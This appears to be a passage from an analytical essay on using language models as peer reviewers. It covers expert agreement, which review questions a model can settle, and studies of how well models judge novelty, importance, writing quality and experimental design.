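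Ryu and colleagues report measured values that can be used in the formula. Three PhD students rated the same 226 criticisms of seven papers. On average, their ratings correlated at 0.640 for whether a criticism was sound and 0.557 for how severe the problem was. The table uses an assumed model reliability of 0.90 and includes an invented question on which experts barely agree. Its last two columns are based on an assumed true correlation of 0.5 between the model and expert opinion. The number of items is the approximate sample needed to detect this correlation 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

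| Question | Expert reliability | Highest observable correlation | Observed if the true value is 0.5 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism sound? | 0.640 | √(0.640 × 0.90) = 0.76 | 0.38 | 50 |
| How severe is the problem? | 0.557 | √(0.557 × 0.90) = 0.71 | 0.35 | 60 |
| Invented question | 0.10 | √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30 | 0.15 | 350 |

These figures are approximate, because the students used coarse three- and four-point scales and the formula assumes that the judges' random errors are independent. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. Severity is the more subjective of the two real questions, yet validating a model on it would take only slightly more work than on the other. Expert disagreement becomes a serious obstacle when it is much greater than this.

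Human ratings are sometimes unreliable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared language models with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers' average ratings for each occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, so even a model with no random error could not be expected to correlate with those averages above about 0.30. A designer should therefore measure agreement on each question rather than infer it from the topic.

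Averaging the ratings of more experts raises the ceiling. If one expert has reliability R, the average of k equally good experts has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Using three experts would raise the reliability of the severity ratings from 0.557 to 0.79. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken English, reports a reliability of 0.979 for the average fluency rating from 80 people, which implies 0.371 for one person. The attenuation formula then predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

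The formula also explains how a model can agree with experts more than they agree with one another. GPT-5.4's soundness ratings correlated with the students' at 0.654, slightly above the 0.640 among the students themselves. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 judges better than the students do, because a model with no random error could have reached √0.640 = 0.80. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay marking, where agreement between two human markers understates how well a program could do.

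Agreement among experts can still mislead, because the formula corrects only for random error. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so a correction for noise would not have revealed that the panels were measuring different things.

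When agreement on a question is low, a study of ordinary size can't show whether the model judges it well. That is a good reason not to rely on the model's answers to that question, but it isn't evidence that the model judges badly.

### Three questions for sorting

The arguments depend on properties of individual questions, and a topic such as "novelty" contains questions of several kinds. A designer can sort them by asking:

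1. Could a proof, a calculation or a quotation settle it?
2. Would two experts given that evidence agree?
3. Is the evidence in front of the model?

If the answer to either of the first two is no, the question should go to a person. If only the evidence is missing, the designer can supply it, for example by giving the model the code or a search tool, or drop the question.

Experts also need to agree on the answer, because a quotation may not settle it. A quotation can prove that a paper compares its method with three others, but experts who have read the paper can still disagree about whether three is enough. To test for agreement, two experts can answer the question separately for a sample of papers. If they often disagree, the designer should reword the question or leave it to people.

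This procedure allows some questions about experimental design and excludes others. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training and inflates its results. If a paper states that the authors selected their input variables using the full dataset before setting the test data aside, that sentence establishes the leak. If the paper doesn't describe this step, the evidence may be in the code. No proof or quotation can settle whether a paper compares its method with enough existing methods, known as baselines. But a designer can ask a narrower question, such as whether a paper that claims to beat every method it cites has left one out of its results.

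Only some questions about novelty can be answered objectively, too. A single earlier paper that did X refutes a claim to be "the first to do X". Zhang and colleagues' system extracts such claims, runs 6 to 12 searches and usually narrows the results to between 60 and 80 papers (from 2,328 to 73 in their worked example) before comparing full texts. They ran it on more than 500 ICLR submissions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related work that authors overlook. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since the relevant paper may be missing from the index or the system may have filtered it out. The claim also has to define X precisely, or experts will disagree about whether the earlier paper did it.

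*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) instead checks whether a paper's methods support the novelty claims in its introduction. The model needs only the paper for this check, but a paper could pass and still repeat old work. Neither check shows whether an idea is interesting.

When assessing writing quality, a search of the text can show that a symbol is undefined, but style is a matter of taste. The table shows the procedure applied to ten questions.

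| Review question | What would settle it? | Would experts then agree? | Is the evidence in front of the model? | Who should answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this derivative correct? | Calculation | Yes | Yes | Model |
| Does every symbol have a definition? | Quotation | Yes | Yes | Model |
| Did test data leak into training? | Quotation or code | Usually | If the paper or code describes the step | Model, if it has the evidence |
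| Does the code reproduce the reported results? | Calculation | Usually | If it can run the code on the data | Model with tools |
| Does a cited work support the claim? | Quotation | Usually | If it can open the cited work | Model with access |
| Is this the first paper to do X? | Quotation from earlier work | If X is precise | If it can search | Model can refute, person decides otherwise |
| Does this error undermine the main result? | Sometimes a proof | Not always | Usually | Person, unless a proof settles it |
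| Are there enough baselines? | Nothing | No | – | Person |
| Is the idea interesting? | Nothing | No | – | Person |
| Is the style good? | Nothing | No | – | Person |

The entries on expert agreement are estimates, so a designer should check them in the relevant field. The model can still answer a question incorrectly even if the question passes all three tests.

The table nevertheless shows a problem with excluding whole topics. A model told not to comment on experimental design might not report leaked test data, which can invalidate a paper's results. A designer who wants the model to report leakage has to list the permitted questions individually, or at least name leakage as an exception.

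## Novelty, importance and writing quality: how well models judge them

Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore novelty and writing quality, and also left importance out of their study. One reason to exclude these topics would be that models judge them badly. The evidence on this is mixed, and the studies are hard to compare because some count how often a model raises a topic, while others compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts. A model that rarely mentions novelty might still judge it well when asked.

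### How often models raise these topics

Language models comment on technical soundness far more often than on novelty. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the aspects of papers that eight models raised with those that human reviewers raised. OpenAI's o1 did best on novelty, but mentioned it in only 10.6% of the cases where human reviewers had. The other seven models mentioned it in 0.6% to 6.7% of those cases. For validity, meaning the soundness of methods and results, the range was 98.5% to 100%.

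These figures are weak evidence of skill. Shin and colleagues score the models by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the models reached about 0.95 on validity. If people raised validity in 91% of cases, a model that raised it every time would have a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. One model, o1-mini, had almost exactly these numbers. The models could therefore have scored this high by commenting on validity every time.

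All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, but at least one newer model shows the same pattern. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. It gave more weight to empirical rigour and implementation than the papers' human reviewers did, who emphasised novelty and clarity.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, gave 12 models 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Their prompt asked every model to assess six dimensions, including novelty, significance and clarity. The models still differed from people in what they counted as new. The share of positive comments that praised an original problem was 21.2 percentage points higher for Llama 3.3 70B than for people, and the share that praised an original method was 15.8 points lower. GPT-4o-mini differed from people by nearly the same amounts, but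 the Gemini models stayed within about a point of people on original problems.

One possible explanation is that authors usually announce a new problem in the introduction, whereas recognising a new method requires knowing the existing ones. Li and colleagues did not check which comments were right, so the differences could also reflect what human reviewers choose to write down. Telling a model to ignore novelty may remove very few flags, because many models seldom criticise it.

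### Novelty

The AAAI pilot provides the largest set of opinions on how well an automated reviewer judges novelty. Authors and committee members rated individual reviews by scoring their agreement with statements from −2 to +2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews' largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they scored an average of 0.67 points higher than human reviews. They did worse on three criteria. Respondents thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

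The most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, but it came from written comments, which are weaker evidence than the ratings. Only 320 comments were usable, and a language model, GPT-5.4, both chose the themes and sorted the comments into them. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system, and some may have expected it to be weak on these points. The questionnaire included a statement about whether a review accurately conveyed a paper's significance and impact, but this is not among the three criteria on which Biswas and colleagues report that AI reviews did worse. The complaint is consistent with results on their SPECS benchmark of injected faults, where a single-prompt reviewer caught 26% of the faults in significance and 61% of those in correctness.

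Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to check novelty judgements against the literature. They collected reviews of 600 recent machine learning papers from people and five automated reviewers. Software extracted each statement about novelty from a review and searched for earlier papers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then rated how well those papers supported the statement, on a five-point scale. The score measures how well founded the reviewer's claims are, so a review can score highly whether or not the paper is original.

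Twenty experienced researchers re-scored the judge's work on 30 papers. Their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.699 when labelling statements as being about novelty, methodology, experiments or clarity. Kappa fell to 0.345 when rating the support for a novelty claim, although the two ratings were within one step of each other 74.8% of the time. The two tasks used scales with different numbers of categories, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

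Phan and colleagues attribute the low figure to the subjectivity of novelty and cite the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees disagreed about whether to accept whole papers. But whether a given earlier paper supports a given statement is a much narrower question, and evidence should help settle it. To tell whether the low figure is due to the judge or to the subjectivity of the question, we would need to know how much experts agree with each other on the same claims.

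Extraction errors may also explain the low agreement. When researchers audited the software, they found that only 42% of the "novelty claims" it had extracted were valid, compared with 90% of the criticisms. Most of the rejected items were not judgements of novelty. The judge and the experts may often have been rating the support for statements that made no claim about novelty, which would lower agreement whatever the judge's ability.

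The study's evidence on objective questions is also weaker than it first appears. Phan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.875 and raw agreement of 76.8% for deciding whether a criticism was valid. If the experts accepted 76.8% of the criticisms, a judge that accepted every one would have the same raw agreement and an F1 of 2 × 0.768 / 1.768 = 0.87. The study therefore doesn't establish that the judge is better at recognising false criticisms than at rating novelty claims.

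An automated reviewer called SEA had the best-supported novelty claims of all the reviewers, scoring 0.854 compared with 0.802 for people. It also described the work as novel in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for people. The scoring method favours reviewers who agree with authors that their work is new, because a claim that a paper is new gets credit whenever the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it isn't new gets full credit only if the search finds the specific earlier paper.

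DeepReview, the only one of the five systems that searched the literature itself, called the work novel in 41% of its claims and had the lowest score, 0.769. Its objections may have been poor, or the benchmark's own search may have missed the papers that supported them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards endorsement but still recommend SEA for checking novelty claims. Their results don't justify that choice, because a reviewer that approved of everything could do well on the same measure.

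### Importance and research taste

Importance is harder to test because there is often no earlier paper or other document to check a judgement against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals in their field written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one to the other. A model has to pick the preferred proposal, so guessing would be right half the time.

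The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have been right 77% of the time. None of the other models beat guessing by more than the margin of error, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

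The 77% figure depends on careful selection. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements with a partner and revise their scores. They kept only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models did badly on these cases, where the experts' preferences were clearest.

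About a quarter of this disagreement came from mistakes that a colleague could correct, even though the criterion looks subjective. In the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Differing expectations about what would work accounted for another 23% of the disagreement, and differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability for 21%.

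The models also focused on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would have got 9. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

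A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search the web. The objection seems reasonable. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, though the other models tested did not improve consistently with more effort.

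Citations, by contrast, don't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two summarised papers would gain citations faster, and models near the frontier at the time did poorly. Its developers suspect that how fast a paper gains citations is a flawed measure of its quality, so a model could do poorly on this test and still have sound judgement.

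*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates research proposals, reports a more favourable result. Two experts and several judge models scored 50 proposals on seven dimensions. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the scores of the three best judge models correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

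The comparison slightly flatters the models, because an average of two experts is easier to match than one expert. The formulas from the previous section show by how much:

- reliability of one expert = 0.56
- reliability of the two experts' average = (2 × 0.56) / (1 + 0.56) = 0.72
- expected correlation between a third, equally good expert and that average = √(0.56 × 0.72) = 0.63

The best judges scored slightly below 0.63, though with 50 proposals the gap could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, they were nearly as good as another expert.

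The proposals may explain why models did so much better here than on *TASTE*. Nine systems wrote the proposals that Liu and colleagues used, and some wrote much more clearly and specifically than others. Differences that large are easy to see and raise every judge's correlation. A single system wrote all the *TASTE* proposals, so a judge had to choose between ideas presented in much the same way. Liu and colleagues also averaged their correlations over the seven dimensions, which could hide a poor result on impact or novelty.

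Both studies used proposals, whereas a reviewer sees a finished paper with results. Phan and colleagues studied finished papers, comparing reviews of accepted and rejected submissions. Human reviews identified a larger share of the known critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the five automated systems showed almost no such difference. Some link between the human reviews and the acceptance decisions was inevitable, because the reviews had helped the conferences make those decisions. The automated reviews did not track the decisions, but the NeurIPS experiments found that such decisions are a noisy guide to merit.

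### Writing quality

In Li and colleagues' study, all 12 models devoted a smaller share of their negative comments to writing quality than human reviewers did. The gap ranged from 5.3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 11.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3 235B. For the broader category of clarity, which also includes organisation and logical flow, the gap reached 20.4 points for GPT-5-mini. Several models instead gave more space to reproducibility, especially missing code or data.

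These percentages are shares of comments, and the models wrote longer reviews. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. If a person lists four weaknesses and a model lists ten, and each list includes one complaint about the writing, the shares are 25% and 10%. Some of the measured gap may come from this difference in length, but Li and colleagues' percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much.

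A model whose reviews contain little about writing may still be able to judge it. The AAAI system had a separate prompt for presentation, and respondents rated its suggestions for improving presentation 0.54 points above those of human reviewers. Its ability to find typos and other presentation errors was also among the five things most often praised in the written comments. In Phan and colleagues' study, an automated reviewer called TreeReview spent about 26% of its effort on formatting and clarity. How much a model's review covers writing seems to depend largely on what its designers ask for.

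In the finance study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores for clear writing also predicted publication in top journals, while its scores for originality did not. Poor judgement is therefore a weaker reason to exclude writing quality than to exclude novelty. A better reason is that comments on writing make reviews longer and can make more serious problems harder to notice. AAAI respondents disliked the AI reviews' attention to minor issues, and leaving out comments on style would reduce it without implying that those comments were wrong.

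### Noise, shared bias and missing literature

Models can misjudge novelty or importance for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Averaging several runs reduces noise but not a bias that every run shares, and adding a second model won't help if it has the same bias. If a model wasn't trained on the relevant earlier work, it needs a way to find it.

Phan and colleagues measured noise by rerunning their scoring with identical prompts and checking whether six types of reviewer (people and the five automated systems) ranked in the same order. Of the 15 pairs of reviewer types, one swapped order on the share of minor flaws found (a reported rank correlation of 0.867), and three did on critical flaws. On novelty, nine pairs swapped (a correlation of −0.200), slightly more than expected if the second order were random.

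The novelty scores were close together, so small fluctuations reordered them. SEA also stayed in first place when Phan and colleagues switched between three judge models. The judging was stable enough to pick out one system with an unusually high score, but not to rank the others from a single run.

The clearest evidence on shared bias comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 105 researchers to compare drafts of literature reviews on topics the researchers knew, some written by people and some by AI systems. They also had a model, Qwen3 235B, choose the better draft in 500 of these comparisons. They then measured how often Qwen agreed with the experts and with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and how often the experts agreed with each other.

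| Question | Model and experts | Expert and expert | Model and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which draft covers the literature better? | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Which has the better structure? | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Which suggests better research? | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

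The two models agreed with each other on overall usefulness in about three comparisons in four, while Qwen3 agreed with the experts in about three in five. The experts agreed with one another 86.1% of the time, so the question was clear enough to answer. The models appear to share a preference that the experts lack. The experts ranked the human drafts first of the ten sources, and Qwen3 ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models reward surface polish and a familiar style.

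An automated reviewer with the same preference might favour papers that a model had helped to write. If a designer checked it against a second model, the two would probably agree, which would hide the bias. Comparing models makes other biases easier to detect, because those biases differ between models. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B rated NeurIPS papers 2.43 points higher than people did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4-mini rated papers lower than people did at all three conferences.

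The table also doesn't fit the idea that models fail mainly on subjective questions. Qwen3 fell furthest short of the experts' agreement with each other on overall usefulness and coverage of the literature, and coverage is probably the most factual of the five questions. On research suggestions, where the experts barely agreed, Qwen3 agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Zhao and colleagues gave the model half credit when experts declared a tie or rejected both drafts, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but gaps of 25 points are too large to dismiss for that reason.

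Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model does better on coverage than on the questions that require synthesis. They base this on the correlation between its ranking of the ten sources and the experts' ranking, which was 0.552 for coverage and 0.430 to 0.467 for the other questions. With only ten sources, this difference could be due to chance.

Human guidance can reduce a shared bias. When Zhao and colleagues gave the model examples of expert judgements on similar drafts and research gaps taken from human-written reviews, the correlation for overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. Examples chosen at random helped less. The method needs expert judgements, and it teaches the model to imitate those experts, including any preference they have for fashionable topics.

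Overlooking earlier work mainly affects judgements of novelty. The AAAI system, which could search the web, rarely invented references. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of its reviews and found one fault, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. But their prompt told the model to disregard preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed. A reviewer with that instruction will tend to miss earlier preprints with the same idea, which are a common reason that machine learning papers turn out not to be novel.

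Phan and colleagues' search, by contrast, found too little. It recovered only 34% of the works reviewers had cited, and the researchers who audited it considered the evidence sufficient for 17% of the novelty claims. For more than half of the reviews, the search results also included the paper under review, which naturally resembles itself. Removing that paper lowered every system's novelty score by 0.064 to 0.074.

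The choice of comparison papers can greatly change a novelty score. Liu and colleagues had a judge model rate how hard it would be to derive each proposal's main idea from existing work. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.3 out of 100 when compared with the whole literature and 17.0 when compared with papers on the same problem. Those papers are part of the whole literature, so an idea that is easy to derive from them should be just as easy to derive from the larger set. The scores probably differ because the judge is given only a few papers at a time and the narrower search finds closer ones.

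Designers who want a model to check novelty should test its search before testing its judgement. Human reviewers often name earlier work that a paper has overlooked, and these references can serve as the test set. If the search finds only a third of them, as Phan and colleagues' did, the model's verdict that nothing similar exists is very weak evidence of novelty, however well the model reasons about the papers it receives.

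## Experimental design: the exclusion most open to dispute

Language models criticise experimental design far more often than novelty, so excluding design criticisms is likely to remove more flags than excluding novelty criticisms. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) groups recurring criticisms into 14 themes, several of which concern design, such as narrow experiments, small-scale validation and incomplete statistical analysis. Complaints about weak baseline comparisons were particularly common in the language models' reviews.

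Complaints about experimental design often come down to opinion, but excluding the whole topic also removes criticisms of leaked test data and misused statistical tests. Kim and colleagues' study of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals provides the best evidence of what is lost.

### How the scientists rated the criticisms

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Thirty-eight of the 82 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Each paper's pre-review manuscript and the reviews of it were public, so human and automated reviewers judged the same text.

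The automated reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open figures and supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. They followed *Nature*'s six reviewing criteria, which include validity, methodology and the use of statistics, so they could criticise experimental design. Each could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

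The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 single criticisms. Then 45 scientists, each working on papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating them on three questions:

1. Correctness: is the main point correct and clearly stated? Scientists were told to answer "no" if they had any doubt.
2. Significance: if the point is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? A significant point would help improve the paper, a typo is marginal, and a point that isn't significant should not be in the review at all.
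3. Evidence: if the point is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it well enough?

A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper. The table shows the average across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
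| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer did, but scientists more often considered the models' correct criticisms significant. As a result, GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two models scored roughly the same as that reviewer.

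The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, because a reviewer who leaves out minor points raises the share of criticisms that pass. Kim and colleagues instead describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and automated ones 4.2. The best-rated humans' criticisms received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, while GPT-5.2's received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer.

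There are two other reasons for caution. The scientists knew which reviews were automated, because the form asked them to compare the AI reviews with the human ones. The papers and their reviews were already public, so the models may have been trained on both.

An automated reviewer that is free to discuss experimental design can evidently still be right most of the time. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study accepted 86.2% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, which had no restriction on discussing design, while people confirmed 83.2% of the flags from Bianchi and colleagues' restricted checker. This is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-5.2 is a newer model, it could run code, and different people judged different papers. Kim and colleagues also don't report correctness separately for criticisms of design.

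### Serious faults that the models found

The scientists could also add written comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 392 of these into strengths and weaknesses of the automated reviewers. Of the 132 comments on strengths, the largest group (45) praised statistical and methodological rigour. Another 28 praised the models for reading the submitted code, and 27 praised specialised technical knowledge. Only 15 were about contradictions between parts of a paper, a typical target for a checker restricted to objective errors.

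One paper used machine learning to predict which proteins interact. Gemini read the code and reported that it did the following:

1. It predicted interactions for the protein pairs in the test set.
2. It added the predicted interactions to the network of proteins that the main model received as input.
3. It tested the main model on the same pairs.

The manuscript mentioned adding predicted interactions but not that they came from the test set. A scientist checked the code and confirmed the leak. GPT-5.2 found that the authors had also used test results to decide which version of the model to keep. Both are experimental design faults that a reader can demonstrate from the code.

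Another paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that measured vibrations of up to 400 Hz, or 400 cycles per second. A sensor needs at least two readings per cycle, so the patch had to take at least 800 readings per second. Gemini pointed out that the submitted code paused for 500 milliseconds between readings. That allows at most two readings per second, which is only enough for vibrations of up to 1 Hz.

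A scientist commented that if this code was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. That condition may not hold, because the authors may have used other code for the experiment. Gemini's criticism shows that the submitted code could not have produced the reported data, but not where the data came from.

In a third case, Claude found the right passage but not the main problem. A paper on deaths during heatwaves and cold snaps used a statistical test to show that the pandemic years differed from earlier ones. Claude objected that there were too few events for a reliable test. The scientist thought this useful but found a more basic fault in how the authors had treated figures from different regions in the same heatwave as independent. The test requires the figures to be independent, and they probably weren't.

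The praise for code reading deserves somewhat less weight. Of the 28 comments, 12 concern individual criticisms. For four of those, all about one paper, the scientist had asked a Claude model to check the claim. For two others, the scientist had not read all of the relevant code. When only another model has checked a claim about code, a "correct" rating is weaker evidence than it is for a claim about the text.

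About 26% of the models' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews, and scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct. Not all of them concerned design, but they show that human reviewers can't be relied on to catch everything an exclusion instruction would suppress.

### Requests that did not suit the field

Of the 260 comments on weaknesses, 54 were complaints that a model lacked knowledge of what is normal in the field. Another 46 were complaints that criticisms were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Both problems mostly affect judgements of experimental design, and they are the best argument for excluding those judgements.

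GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper from CERN, the European laboratory, is a good example. The authors calculated an asymmetry from the numbers of certain particle events. GPT-5.2's argument went like this:

1. To count the events, the authors fitted a curve to their data. They took several of the numbers that define its shape from simulations and kept them fixed.
2. Different fixed values would give a different count, and therefore a different asymmetry.
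3. The paper doesn't list the fixed values or provide the full statistical model.
4. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the result, so the authors should publish this information.

In many fields this would be a sensible request. The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the information was missing but called it irrelevant to this paper. The scientist explained that CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it, except in special cases.

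GPT-5.2's criticism combined the question of whether the paper lists the fixed values with the question of whether it should. The model was right about what the paper contained but wrong about what the field required. Only the first question passes all three tests for a question that a model can answer, because a search of the text settles it, whereas the answer to the second depends on a convention that isn't in the paper.

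In a similar case, an ecology paper used statistical models to project global biodiversity losses. Claude objected that the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The scientist replied that Claude didn't understand "how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive. This is a fair point about the top of the range, but it doesn't settle whether models at the bottom can support a global projection, which Claude had also questioned.

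Authors could not realistically meet some requests. Claude criticised a study of brain disorders for using gene expression data from healthy people, since the disorders may change gene expression. The scientist agreed that this was accurate but found it unhelpful, because the authors could only mention it as a limitation.

A field's conventions can also be bad. One scientist complained that a model had focused on statistical rigour, although the machine learning community no longer cared much about it. Another described a shortcoming as "Unfortunately, still common" in physics. Kim and colleagues counted both comments as evidence that the model didn't know the field's norms, but a journal that wanted to raise standards might welcome the model's criticisms. The designer of an automated reviewer has to decide whether it should apply the field's current standards or stricter ones.

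According to Kim and colleagues, criticisms that ignored a field's norms were usually accurate but exaggerated the seriousness of the problem. Excluding criticisms of design would therefore remove many true statements along with the exaggeration, and might barely improve precision if the designer counts every true statement as a success. The 100 comments also don't show how common these two problems were, because the scientists gave 1,377 ratings to the models' criticisms and commenting was optional.

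The third most common weakness (37 comments) was claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a calibration that did so. Whether a paper includes a calibration is a factual question, so a reviewer restricted to objective errors could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by overlooking the definition of a symbol.

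### How far the scientists agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated all the criticisms. The table shows how well the two sets of ratings matched. Each question covers fewer criticisms than the one before, because scientists rated significance only for correct criticisms and evidence only for those at least marginally significant.

| | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
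|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Criticisms rated by both | 908 | 743 | 583 |
| Raw agreement | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Scientists agreed much more about correctness than about significance, as measured by raw agreement and AC1. Kappa was slightly lower for correctness because of the kappa paradox.

The scientists answered "correct" about 89% of the time, which puts chance agreement at about 0.80 for kappa but only 0.20 for AC1:

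- kappa = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28
- AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82

The answers on significance were more varied. Chance agreement there is about 0.42 for kappa and 0.29 for AC1, which is a much smaller difference:

- kappa = (0.599 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.31
- AC1 = (0.599 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.44

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because the answers were lopsided, but the low kappa for correctness reflects real disagreement about which criticisms were false. Both scientists accepted 743 criticisms and both rejected 36, but they split on the other 129. That makes 201 rejections (36 × 2 + 129), and the other scientist agreed with only 72 of them, or 36%. Some of this disagreement may be about clarity, since scientists also had to reject criticisms that were correct but unclear. Either way, one expert's rejection is weak evidence that a criticism is wrong.

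The comparison between correctness and significance is also unfair because correctness has two possible answers and significance has three. Both statistics adjust for the difference in chance agreement, which is one half with two equally likely answers and one third with three, but a third answer also forces people to make a finer distinction. The reported values also fit the versions of the formulas that count it as a complete disagreement when one person answers "significant" and another "marginally significant".

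The published counts allow significance to be treated as a yes-or-no question. Both scientists rated the evidence for 583 criticisms, which means that both considered them at least marginally significant. They agreed that another 55 were not significant. They therefore agreed on whether a criticism was worth keeping in the review in 638 of 743 cases (85.9%), almost the same rate as for correctness. AC1 is also nearly the same as for correctness, at about 0.81, while kappa is higher, at about 0.44.

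If the line is instead drawn between "significant" and the other two answers, the scientists disagreed in between 193 and 298 cases, so their agreement was between 60% and 74%. They agreed about as well on whether a point belonged in a review as on whether it was correct, but they often disagreed about whether it was important.

Raters also agreed more on whether a criticism was correct when it came from a model (kappa 0.47) than when it came from a human reviewer (0.12). The models had to state each claim separately and support it with quotations, which may have made their mistakes easier to recognise. If so, a required format could make criticisms of experimental design easier to check without banning them.

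### Which design questions need a specialist

A model can reasonably judge a design question when the paper, its code or a rule of statistics sets the standard. It can check whether test data influenced training, whether the submitted code could produce the reported measurements and whether the data meet a statistical test's assumptions. It can also check whether a paper reports the results its claims require. GPT-5.2 pointed out that a chemistry paper claimed "stereo-controlled" reactions, meaning control over the three-dimensional arrangement of the product's atoms, but did not report how much of each arrangement the reactions produced. A scientist agreed that the omission mattered for one of the compounds and noted that the human reviewers had not mentioned it.

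Researchers can test a model on questions like these by creating the flaws themselves. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses pairs of experiment designs in which one design contains an injected flaw. In one of its prompts, the model is told the type of flaw and has to say which design contains it. This task has a right answer, but it is easier than reviewing a paper, where nobody tells the reviewer that a flaw exists.

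It takes a specialist to judge whether a sample is large enough for the field, whether authors should share certain data and whether an extra experiment is feasible. The model can still report facts, such as the sample size or the lack of a control, as long as someone checks that anything it reports as missing really is missing.

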